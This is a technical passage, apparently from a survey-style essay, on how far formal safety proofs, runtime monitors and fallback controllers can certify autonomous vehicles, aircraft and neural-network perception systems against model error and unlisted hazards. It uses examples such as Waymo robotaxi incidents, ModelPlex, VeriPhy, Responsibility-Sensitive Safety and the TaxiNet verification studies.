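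One weakness of the comparison is that Waymo did the analysis itself. However, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. Another weakness is that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). A human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be injured, so the empty miles make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better. They cannot explain the figures for people outside the car, such as the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. I find the evidence convincing that these cars injure fewer people on these streets.

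The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American average, we would expect them to have fewer than three over the distance Waymo has driven. Even no fatal crashes at all over that distance would not quite show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's rate is lower.

The record falls far short of the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. Even with no failures, that would only support a failure rate below about one in 4.5 million hours. To support a rate below one in a billion hours, the fleet would have to drive about 60 billion miles without a failure.

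The figures also apply only to the streets and software they were measured on. Waymo's comparison, for example, leaves out freeways. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reliability measured in one environment doesn't carry over to another. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so miles driven with old software are only indirect evidence about an update. As the example of the half-full tank with the faulty valve showed, a record without accidents is weak evidence that a proof's assumptions hold.

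### Bounds from physics

Engineers have a good reply to much of this because they rarely start from data alone. They know that water does not appear from nowhere and that a tyre can push on the road only as hard as friction allows. These laws have passed tests on countless other systems, so an engineer who uses them has evidence that the plant's own test record could never supply. In terms of the trilemma, the engineer gives up the third property and assumes something about the unmeasured states, but has strong grounds for the assumption.

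Huang and colleagues recommend getting $L$ in this way, from equations of known form whose parameters lie within known limits. In their simulated car, the model's error depends only on speed and steering angle, so the equations show that it is the same everywhere on the map, and nobody has to measure it street by street. The error is also a mirror image for left and right turns. ForeReach did not use this symmetry, but an engineer who knew about it could have applied the data from one direction to the other. (Real cars are only roughly symmetric, so the engineer would have to allow for uneven loads and tyre wear.)

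The researchers also tested how precise such knowledge must be. They computed $L$ from the form of the equations and a range for each parameter, without using the real values:

| Range of the parameters | Safe plans certified | False certificates in the unmeasured region |
|---|---|---|
| ±5% | 99.3% | 0 |
| ±10% | 97.5% | 0 |
| ±20% | 87.0% | 0 |

Even rough knowledge of the parameters was enough for most plans, which is encouraging. But the true values lay at the centre of each range, and the equations had exactly the right form.

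Physics also helps with testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can design a mechanical part for more stress than it will ever meet, and infer that it will be reliable under normal stress. The inference depends on continuity. A brake that holds at twice the normal load, for example, will almost certainly hold at the normal load. Software lacks this continuity. On the A320 at Warsaw, a small change in the load on one landing gear could determine whether the spoilers deployed fully or not at all. But engineers can read software and prove things about it, which they cannot do with a tyre. So it makes sense to use proof for the program, physical laws for the form of the plant's equations, and measurement for the numbers in them.

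This division of labour fails if the equations lack a term. The point mass that ForeReach wrongly certified did obey Newton's laws, but the equations given to ForeReach left out a force that began at higher speeds. Widening the known parameters by 20% would not have accounted for that force. The engineer would have had to suspect that it existed or take measurements at higher speeds.

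## Can a running system notice that its model no longer holds?

ForeReach certified an unsafe plan because nobody had measured the force that begins at higher speeds. Once a real machine reaches those speeds, its motion differs from what the model predicts, and a program called a runtime monitor can detect the difference by comparing the two. An alarm is only useful if something can respond to it, so a monitor usually comes with a simpler fallback controller that takes over when the alarm is raised.

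### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha described Simplex, the best-known arrangement of this kind, in a 2001 paper. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the plant, a verified controller serves as a fallback, and a monitor switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

For the car approaching a wall, the fallback is full braking. The monitor only has to check that full braking would still stop the car before the wall if it began at the next decision, not whether the command is sensible. This is the condition from the car's earlier proof, which at 20 m/s lets the car accelerate only if the wall is at least 27.5 metres away. It works equally well when an unverified neural network chooses the commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes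 this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes commands but may carry them out only while the monitor permits it.

The 27.5-metre figure comes from a model in which the brakes deliver 8 m/s². Simplex therefore protects the car from bad software, but not from a wet road. Mitsch and Platzer say that earlier approaches of this kind assume the system matches its model perfectly. Their method, ModelPlex, also monitors whether the system's behaviour fits the model.

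### Could the model have done that?

The obvious thing to monitor in the water tank is the safety property, $0 \le x \le m$. But if that check fails, the water is already on the floor. Monitoring the invariant from the proof is no better, because once the invariant is false, the proof no longer shows that the controller can keep the tank safe. (For the tank, the invariant and the safety property happen to be the same.)

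ModelPlex instead compares each reading with the one before and asks whether the model could have produced the change. The safety proof was about every run of the model, written with square brackets. The monitor needs only one run that explains what happened, which differential dynamic logic writes with angle brackets. Let $\alpha$ be one control cycle, $x$ the earlier level, and $x^+$, $f^+$ and $t^+$ the level, flow command and elapsed time at the new reading. The question is whether

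$$\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x = x^+ \wedge f = f^+ \wedge t = t^+)$$

is true. No computer could evaluate this quickly as it stands, since it contains a differential equation and a free choice of flow. The theorem prover removes these one at a time, before the system is ever switched on:

- The cycle begins with $f := *$, which allows any flow. The formula therefore asks whether some suitable $f$ exists, and since the flow has to end up as $f^+$, the only candidate is $f^+$ itself.
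- The test on the flow becomes $-1 \le f^+ \le (m-x)/\varepsilon$.
- After $T$ seconds the differential equation gives a level of $x + f^+T$ and a stopwatch reading of $T$. The stopwatch has to show $t^+$, so $T = t^+$ and the new level must be $x + f^+t^+$.
- The conditions $x \ge 0$ and $t \le \varepsilon$ must hold throughout the cycle. The level changes in a straight line, so it is enough to check both ends.

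What remains is ordinary arithmetic:

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon} \;\wedge\; x^+ = x + f^+t^+ \;\wedge\; x \ge 0 \;\wedge\; x^+ \ge 0 \;\wedge\; 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon.$$

An engineer could have written this formula by inspecting the model, but Mitsch and Platzer point out that it is easy to make mistakes that way. For example, an engineer who sees the statement $t := 0$ might require $t^+ = 0$, even though time has passed since the reset. When the prover derives the formula, it also produces a proof that the formula is correct.

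The monitor detects the faulty valve long before the tank overflows. If the tank holds 5 litres and the command is 1 litre per second, it should hold 6 litres after one second. The sensor reads 6.05, which does not satisfy the equation, so the alarm sounds while the tank still has room for almost 4 litres.

Harder models produce longer monitors. An older version of the software produced a monitor formula with 19,850 operators for a model of freeway speed limits. A computer can still evaluate it quickly, because the work grows only in proportion to the formula's length.

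### Checking the past, the command and the next second

Mitsch and Platzer call the formula above a model monitor. It can only run after the plant has responded, so ModelPlex adds two checks that run after the controller has chosen a command but before the valves move.

| Monitor | What it asks | What happens if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | Could the model have produced the change since the last reading? | The fallback takes over |
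| Controller monitor | Does the model allow this command in this state? | A safe command replaces it |
| Prediction monitor | Will the invariant survive until the next decision, even if the plant departs from the model by up to a stated amount? | A safe command replaces it |

For the tank, the controller monitor is essentially the limit on $f^+$. The prediction monitor needs a bound $D$ on how far the real flow may differ from the command, and it applies the stricter rule from the repaired proof, $f^+ \le (m-x)/\varepsilon - D$. The prover has to consider the error over only one cycle at a time, which is easier than redoing the whole proof with the error included.

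Mitsch and Platzer simulated a one-litre tank with a controller that ran every two seconds, a controller monitor and a model monitor. Four seconds in, the controller commanded too much flow, so the controller monitor rejected the command and the fallback drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an extra 0.05 litres per second flowed in. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was fine. The model monitor raised the alarm at 14 seconds. By then 0.1 litres too much had entered, but the tank still had enough room for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

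### What the theorems guarantee

The theorem about the past has three conditions: the model has a safety proof, the system started in a permitted state, and every pair of successive readings has passed the model monitor. If all three hold, the latest state is safe. This follows because each pair corresponds to a run of the model, runs can be joined end to end, and the safety proof covers every run.

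This theorem does not rule out an overflow between two readings. Suppose the level is 9 litres and the command is 0.5 litres per second. A surge lifts the water over the rim, but one second later the level has settled at 9.5 litres. The two readings fit the model exactly. Only a bound on how far the plant can stray between readings rules this out.

The guarantee about the future also depends on such a bound. If a command passes the prediction monitor and the deviation stays within $D$, the tank stays safe until the next decision. It is then still safe when the model monitor detects a deviation, and the fallback can take over. After that, the tank stays safe only if the fallback can handle whatever deviation continues. If nobody can state a bound, Mitsch and Platzer promise only a best-effort response at the earliest possible time.

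So a monitored system still needs a bound on its model's error, but monitoring offers evidence about whether that bound holds, because a deviation larger than $D$ will often appear in the readings.

### Robust monitors and false alarms

Real readings never match an exact equation such as $x^+ = x + f^+t^+$, so a monitor for the exact model would keep handing the tank to its fallback. The remedy is to derive the monitor from a model that allows for error. If the flow may be off by up to $D$, the check becomes

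$$|x^+ - x - f^+t^+| \le D\,t^+.$$

The error may fluctuate during the cycle, but this doesn't matter, because a constant error equal to its average would have led to the same level.

Allowing for sensor error as well can hide a real fault. Suppose $D$ is 0.02 litres per second, each reading may be wrong by 0.05 litres, and a valve lets in 0.05 litres per second more than commanded. After one second the level is 0.05 litres too high. The monitor has to tolerate a discrepancy of $0.02 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.12$ litres, so it raises no alarm, nor does it for any later pair of readings one second apart. Over ten seconds the discrepancy grows to 0.5 litres, but the allowance grows to only 0.3 litres. A monitor that compares readings ten seconds apart would detect the fault, but it would take longer to do so.

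False alarms and missed alarms also weaken the safety guarantee. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes work by Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor whose delay and rates of missed and false alarms have been measured. This gives a bound on the probability of failure over a limited time, which is weaker than a proof that failure cannot happen.

### From the model to machine code

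A monitor is itself a program, and an error in it could undo everything. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, carried the proof all the way down to the instructions that a processor executes. They used three theorem provers:

- KeYmaera X proves that the model is safe and generates a "sandbox", a program that runs the untrusted controller, checks its commands and compares the sensor readings with the model.
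- In Isabelle/HOL, the researchers verified a checker for KeYmaera X's proofs. They also proved that the sandbox can safely replace real numbers with intervals of 32-bit integers. A comparison of two intervals can come out true, false or unknown, and the sandbox treats "unknown" as a failed check.
- In HOL4, they proved that a program in the language CakeML implements the sandbox correctly. CakeML's compiler has a correctness proof of its own, so the result extends to machine code for ARM and x64 processors.

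The example was a small wheeled robot that drove towards an obstacle 75 cm away at up to 25 cm per second. A control cycle took at most 220 milliseconds, in which the robot could travel 5.5 cm, so the controller had to stop it when less than 5.5 cm remained. One of the untrusted controllers deliberately sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it, and the monitors did not raise excessive false alarms.

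They raised few partly because the check on the plant was loose. Bohrer and colleagues did not require the robot to be where the equation put it. With $d^+$ for the measured distance and $v$ for the speed, they required only

$$d^+ \ge v\,(\varepsilon - t^+),$$

meaning that enough room remained for the rest of the cycle. A robot that drives 10% too fast passes this check easily while the obstacle is far away. If the full 220 milliseconds have gone by, the right-hand side is zero, and the alarm sounds only when the robot has used up all its room apart from the few centimetres of margin built into the measurement. The exact monitor for the tank gives much earlier warning, at the price of more alarms that don't matter.

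The guarantee still depends on the soundness of the provers' cores and the arithmetic solver, and on the untrusted controller being unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory. The theorem about the machine code also assumes that every sensor reading is exact. The robot's distance sensor could be off by 3 cm, which the researchers covered with a safety margin of about the same size, but it also detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. When the check on the plant fails, the verified program leaves its control loop and runs unverified recovery code supplied by the user.

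### Certificates that go stale

Even with a correct model, a certificate can expire while the computer is still working on the next one. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a car following another. Computing and verifying a new command takes 20 milliseconds, but the current certificate is valid for only 19 more. A scheduler that checks only whether the certificate is valid now will start the computation, which will finish a millisecond too late.

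Malik's solution is to convert the certificate's margin into time. Suppose the margin $h$ never shrinks faster than some rate $\alpha(h)$. Then the time before it runs out is at least

$$\Phi = \int_0^{h} \frac{ds}{\alpha(s)}.$$

In the car example, $h$ is the gap between the cars minus 5.55 metres, and the closing speed is at most $\sqrt{16 + 16h}$ m/s. The integral works out to

$$\Phi = \frac{\sqrt{16 + 16h} - 4}{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

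so a gap of 8.55 metres, with $h = 3$, is good for at least half a second. If a new command takes 50 milliseconds and the computer takes readings every 5, it starts work when $\Phi$ falls to 60 milliseconds, which allows two readings' worth of slack. If only 5 milliseconds remain and no new command has arrived, the fallback takes over.

Malik compared this rule with four others in simulation. Two rules that used only the gap, and acted when it fell to 3 or to 5.55 metres, triggered the fallback too late in every setting. Malik's rule kept the car safe throughout. Another rule, which simulated the car's motion afresh at each reading, also kept it safe, but took 121 microseconds per check compared with 2 for Malik's. But in most of the settings, Malik's rule never had to request a new command, so the simulations seldom tested the handover that the theory is about.

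The proof assumes that the computing time has a known limit, that the switch to the fallback takes no time, and that the fallback then keeps the car safe forever. It also takes the closing speed from the model, in which the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s². If that car hits something and stops abruptly, the time runs out faster than $\Phi$ indicates. A monitor could detect this with a single subtraction, because in the model $\Phi$ cannot fall by more than the time that has passed. Malik's scheduler does not make this check.

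### Alarms that come too late

Fast detection doesn't help if the fault appears only when the plant needs the faulty part. The car on the wet road starts braking fully 25 metres from the wall, at 20 m/s. After a tenth of a second, its speed is 19.4 m/s, not the speed predicted by the model, 19.2 m/s. A good monitor could detect this at once, but by then the wall is 23 metres away and the car needs over 31 metres to stop. The fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing.

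A monitor can measure the brakes' performance only when the car uses them. The controller could brake gently now and then to measure the grip, much as Åström suggested that adaptive controllers make small test movements, but light braking doesn't show how the tyres will behave at their limit. The alternative is to assume weaker brakes from the start, which again requires the engineer to choose a bound.

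A monitor can also miss a fault because its readings are wrong. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of how cyber-physical systems withstand faults and attacks, describes the Stuxnet malware, which destroyed centrifuges in Iran. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor data and played them back to the operators while it drove the rotors to destructive speeds. That recording would have matched a monitor's model of the plant. Only an independent measurement, such as vibration, could have shown that the plant was behaving differently.

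### Aircraft cannot stop and wait

Platzer's lecture slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, list how a monitor can respond to each kind of violation. It can override a bad command. If a starting assumption is false, it can refuse to switch the system on. If the model's physics is wrong, it can only trigger the best fallback available.

A robot can stop and a tank can close its inlet, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre, such as circling at a safe height, which works only until the fuel runs out. Proving the manoeuvre safe also requires a model of the aircraft. If ice on the wings has invalidated the equations behind the main controller, it has probably invalidated those behind the fallback too.

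Researchers have tried to make the fallback less dependent on the model. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from its model, and a fallback controller designed to tolerate certain physical failures. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) does not require engineers to verify the fallback in advance; instead, the system decides during operation when to switch. This relaxes the demands on the fallback's software, but predicting the effects of its commands still requires a model of the plant.

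*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests in which a control barrier function supervised a human pilot on the VISTA F-16, a fighter jet converted for research. It enforced limits on acceleration and altitude and kept the jet inside a set area, separately and in combination. It changed the pilot's commands only when they were unsafe, and then as little as possible. The jet stayed within its limits throughout extensive testing. This is good evidence that the method works on a fast aircraft with real sensors and delays, but the tests were designed to check its response to unsafe pilot commands, not to errors in the model of the jet.

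Test pilots sometimes fly aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known, because the purpose of the flight is to learn more about it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses conformal prediction to warn pilots before a manoeuvre exceeds a limit. The researchers calibrate the alerts on simulated flights with varied aircraft parameters, so the guaranteed error rate holds only if the real flight resembles the simulated ones.

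Aviation has had a standard for this approach since 2017, when ASTM International published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers "run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance" for functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way. It divides the work among an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. The untrusted part can be a neural network or a component from a car, and manufacturers can update it after certification with little extra paperwork. The other parts must meet the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires. A person may serve as the recovery function, although the X-15 and 737 MAX accidents showed that people with an off switch may not use it in time. One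 worked example is a ground collision avoidance system, which pulls an aircraft up when it is about to fly into terrain.

The standard mainly addresses software that gives bad commands. Monitoring for changes in the plant seems to be much rarer. Bulusu finds that most defences assume the plant stays within a known range of behaviour and treat departures as noise or drift, and that few deployed systems explicitly monitor for changes in the dynamics. This judgement is based on the research literature, not a count of systems in service. Bulusu adds that few deployed defences check their timing assumptions during operation, although for the water tank this only requires measuring the elapsed time and checking that $t^+ \le \varepsilon$.

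## What if the surroundings cannot be listed in advance?

A runtime monitor can check only what its model describes. The model of the car braking in front of a wall has two state variables, the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. If a child runs into the road ahead of the car, both variables keep changing as the equations predict, so the monitor raises no alarm. The car hits the child, although it still stops short of the wall as the proof guarantees.

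### Uncertain numbers and missing variables

Engineers may not know the car's exact braking rate, but they can allow for that by assuming only that it is at least 6 m/s². Assuming a lower minimum would not make the proof cover the child, because the safety property $d \ge 0$ concerns only the wall. Assigning a probability to every braking rate would not help either, because the model would still not include the child.

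Some omissions do less damage because they affect a variable already in the model. If a neighbour puts a hose into the water tank, the level rises faster than the controller commanded. The repaired proof covers this as long as the hose and the valve error together add no more than $D$, and a monitor would detect a larger inflow. But a worker who climbs into the tank to clean it can drown while the level is well below the rim and within its limits, and the model has no variable for people in the tank.

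An engineer who thinks of the child can add a pedestrian to the model and redo the proof. The model would also need dogs, cyclists and mattresses that fall off lorries, and no calculation shows when the list is complete. A catch-all variable doesn't help, because if the model lets an object appear at any distance at any moment, the only safe controller is one that never moves the car.

Testing has the same difficulty. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) discuss listing every driving scenario and testing a car on each. They object that developers may tune the car to the list, and that even if they don't, success on the listed scenarios is weak evidence of how the car will handle similar ones.

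### Operational design domains

Developers can also shorten the list by restricting where the vehicle operates. An operational design domain states the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain streets, speeds up to 20 m/s, daylight and dry roads. Developers can then use it as an assumption in a proof.

This works best when someone can enforce the conditions. A fence along a railway line keeps most children off the track, so the assumption that the track is clear is usually true. A taxi company can choose its streets and suspend its service in snow, but it can't keep pedestrians, other drivers or the mattress off those streets, so they are all inside the domain.

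The vehicle also has to detect when it has left the domain. Speed and location are easy to check. Fog and glare are harder, because they impair the same cameras the vehicle uses to detect them. Many conditions also change gradually, so someone has to decide when "daylight" ends. Designers also can't write a check for a condition they didn't anticipate.

### Two problems with driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis have met conditions that their software did not handle well. As far as anyone outside the company knows, nobody had formally verified these cars, but the events suggest what a safety proof's assumptions would have to cover.

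On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire caused the failure and that it affected 130,000 homes and businesses. Some Waymo cars stopped at the dark signals and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic signals. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the software treats them as four-way stops, and the company said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 of them during the power failure. But the cars occasionally requested confirmation before proceeding. Smart Cities Dive reports that these requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond, and that the company told its cars to pull over and park.

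A model with one car and one dark signal would have included the condition but missed the failure, because it had no variable for the number of other cars asking for help at the same time. Requests are presumably spread out on an ordinary day, but a blackout produces them all at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the same blackout disrupted cellular networks. This threatened the cars' link to their remote staff when they needed it most.

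Stopping is also a good fallback for a single car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city's streets during an earthquake or a fire. A proof that each car avoids collisions would not cover that harm. Waymo's later update gives the cars more information about regional power failures, which amounts to adding one of the missing variables.

School buses are a different case, because any sensible list would include them. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall for a software defect that could cause its cars to pass such buses after slowing or stopping. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator is reviewing whether the software update fixed the defect. Most of the incidents happened after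 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

The review is not a finding against the company, and the regulator has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. But the cars slowed at first, which suggests that they had detected something they should stop for. If so, the condition was on the list, and the rule for handling it was wrong or incomplete.

### Other drivers

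Other drivers are especially hard to model because they react to what the car does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a developer of self-driving technology, explain why this undermines simulation. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software almost perfectly. Once in a hundred million cases, a new version makes a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator may not model that confusion, because the old version never caused it.

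The game proof for ACAS X allowed the other pilot any manoeuvre within limits. The same approach would rule out driving on a busy motorway, because a car in a middle lane with vehicles on every side cannot ensure that none of them hits it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car would have to stay in the car park to avoid such positions.

They therefore propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. Under RSS, a car prepares for the worst that other road users might *reasonably* do. The rules formalise common-sense driving, such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and giving way to a car that is stuck in the junction even when the light is green.

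The rule for following another car gives a minimum gap. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond and might accelerate at up to $a$ in the meantime. After that it brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The gap has to be at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

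or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

For example, both cars are doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s², and the braking rates are 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 for the front car. Then

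$$d_{\min} = 15 + 0.375 + \frac{31.5^2}{12} - \frac{30^2}{16} \approx 98.1 - 56.3 = 41.8\ \text{metres}.$$

An induction like the one for the tank proves that this gap is enough. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car responds by braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the formula ensures that it doesn't reach the front car in the meantime. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of the proof in KeYmaera X, for motion along the lane.

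The proof depends on the front car's braking rate, and the rear car has no way of knowing it. This is what happens if the rear car leaves exactly 41.8 metres and responds as slowly as the rule allows:

| Front car | Gap needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 41.8 m | No collision |
| Brakes at 9 m/s² | 48.1 m | 8.7 m/s (31 km/h) |
| Hits an obstacle and stops dead | 98.1 m | 26 m/s (94 km/h) |

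A larger $b_f$ would cover a front car that brakes slightly harder than assumed. But the formula has no variable for the obstacle, so the only way to allow for it is to set $b_f$ to infinity, which removes the last term and leaves 98.1 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider that option and reject it because treating every car ahead as if it were standing still "does not allow a normal flow of traffic".

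Their defence is that RSS assigns responsibility for crashes and doesn't promise that none will occur. They prove that nobody collides if all road users follow the rules. If there is a collision, whoever broke the rules is responsible. A car that kept 41.8 metres behind one that stopped dead followed the rules, so under RSS the crash is not its fault.

This reading of the theorem is correct, and human drivers rely on similar assumptions every day. But it means that the certificate is about liability, while passengers mostly want to know how likely they are to be hurt. That depends on how often other people break the rules, which someone has to measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose values such as $b_f$, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

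Blame is less clear when a hazard is out of sight. In one of the paper's examples, a car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the car behind has no room to swerve and hits the vehicle. The rear driver was entitled to assume that the car in front would keep a safe distance from anything ahead of it. The driver who swerved broke the rules but took no part in the collision. The paper concedes that in such a case nobody may be clearly responsible.

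The rules also allow the assumption that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't suddenly run out. The model now includes the child, but only if the child behaves sensibly, whereas a careful human driver would still slow down outside a school.

### Cameras and the images they produce

The vehicle-following rule takes the gap and the speeds as given. A real vehicle has to estimate them from its sensors, often by using a neural network to process camera images. A proof about such a vehicle needs a model of the images the camera will produce in each position, and nobody can write an equation for how sunlight, puddles and tyre marks will change those images.

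Researchers often study this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing that helps steer an aircraft along the ground. A camera on the wing photographs the runway or taxiway, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle relative to that line. A simple controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

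In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues worked with a small network for the same taxiing task. Its input is a grey image of only 8 by 16 pixels. They replaced the camera with a generator, a neural network that they trained to draw runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that account for other variation in the scene. Joining the two networks end to end gives a single network with four inputs, few enough for existing verification tools to handle.

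The researchers then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a cell-by-cell method like the one Julian and Kochenderfer had applied to collision avoidance. They proved that the aircraft stays on the 20-metre-wide runway from any starting position, provided it doesn't initially point too far off course. They also proved that if it starts within 10° of the runway's direction, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

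Both results hold only for images that the generator can produce. It was trained on 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also had to narrow the range of the two extra numbers, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range.

The generator was checked by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image it could draw. This is a good way to compare generators, but it doesn't establish the conformance that the proof needs. Even if every real image is close to a generated one, a network may respond differently to the two. *SAVER* (2024) describes a test of the taxiing task with random noise added to every pixel. An aircraft that started 5 metres from the centreline could not get within 1 metre of it over the next 100 metres with at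 least 90% likelihood. This doesn't contradict the proof, which had a looser goal and no such noise, but dirt on a lens or a failing sensor might produce images that the generator never draws.

### Measured error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced both the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran the network, Boeing's TaxiNet, on 11,108 images and counted how often its output was right. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network picked the correct heading class out of three 67.5% of the time. At each time step, their model draws an estimate using the measured probabilities, the controller acts on it, and the aircraft moves. A program then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35° off course.

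This method works for a network of any size and needs no model of the camera. Its result depends on the data, because the researchers assume that the images are representative and that conditions don't change afterwards. The model also treats the errors at successive steps as independent. For an aircraft pointing straight ahead, the probability of four wrong headings in a row would then be $0.325^4$, or about 1%. But if low sun on wet concrete causes the first error, it will probably cause the next three too.

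Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check on the network's internal values that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. The system then takes another picture, and stops after too many rejections. Of the test images, 82.1% passed, and among these the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. The check might also help detect that the aircraft has left its operational design domain. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would happen by chance about once in 30 million tries, so such a run would be a strong sign that conditions had changed. However, the researchers measured the check on the same set of images, so its performance in other conditions, such as fog, is unknown, and a network can be wrong about an unfamiliar image that passes the check.

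Light alone makes a large difference. When Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split TaxiNet's test images by brightness, the network got the heading right for 91.25% of the bright ones and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then computed the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over 40 time steps, starting on or near the correct course:

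| Light | Worst-case probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images mixed at random | 30.7% |

The last row pools all the images, as earlier work did. It overstates the danger tenfold on a bright day and badly understates it in the dark, so it does not match the risk on any real trip.

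Watson and colleagues also give a rule for trips on which nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. If the probability of failure is at most $\epsilon$ in each stretch, whatever the light, and each stretch leaves the aircraft in a state from which the next can safely begin, then the probability of failure over $k$ stretches is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. An expert must still list the possible conditions in advance and supply images for each one, so snow on the runway is covered only if it is on the list.

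*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) describes a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. An engineer can read from these ranges which conditions the proof covers. This was not possible with the generator of Katz and colleagues, because its extra inputs had no definite physical meaning.

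The paper also reports results on an emergency-braking problem. With grey images and an older generator, the previous best tool could not determine whether the system fails from 38% of the starting states, while the new procedure determined this for all of them. On a colour version that no one had verified before, the procedure used the new generator and determined this for over 80%. But within a given state, the generator's images vary only with its physical inputs, so if none of those inputs represents fog, the proof doesn't cover fog. Akinwande and colleagues say that the guarantee holds only as far as the image model is faithful.

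### Which assumptions researchers state

Papers on safety guarantees often leave such conditions out. In November 2025 Li and colleagues published a survey of 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and labelled each by subject, some with more than one label. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned modelling, such as the form of the equations or how well they fit the controlled system. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, and 7.1% concerned the environment and other agents.

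Assumptions about perception were rare, even among those behind safety guarantees, where one would expect perception to matter most. Assumptions about neural components were also rare, although many of the systems contained such components. The few that the survey found mostly described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. Most papers treated a network like any other mathematical function.

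The percentages describe the assumptions researchers write down, which may differ from those engineers check in practice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their search probably favoured papers on modelling and verification over papers on perception. They may also have counted some assumptions about sensors under the broadest modelling label, and page limits may have led researchers to omit others. But a reader who wants to know whether a theorem applies to a particular vehicle has only the published assumptions.

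The survey recommends stating perception requirements as numbers, such as the longest acceptable delay or the smallest share of pedestrians that a detector must find. It also cites a 2021 proof by Yang and Ozay about a controller that sometimes receives no measurement. They assume that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing, which a vehicle can check during operation by counting the missing ones. Checking what share of pedestrians a detector finds is much harder, because a vehicle can't count the pedestrians it misses.

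## Could such certificates make an AI that acts in the world safe?

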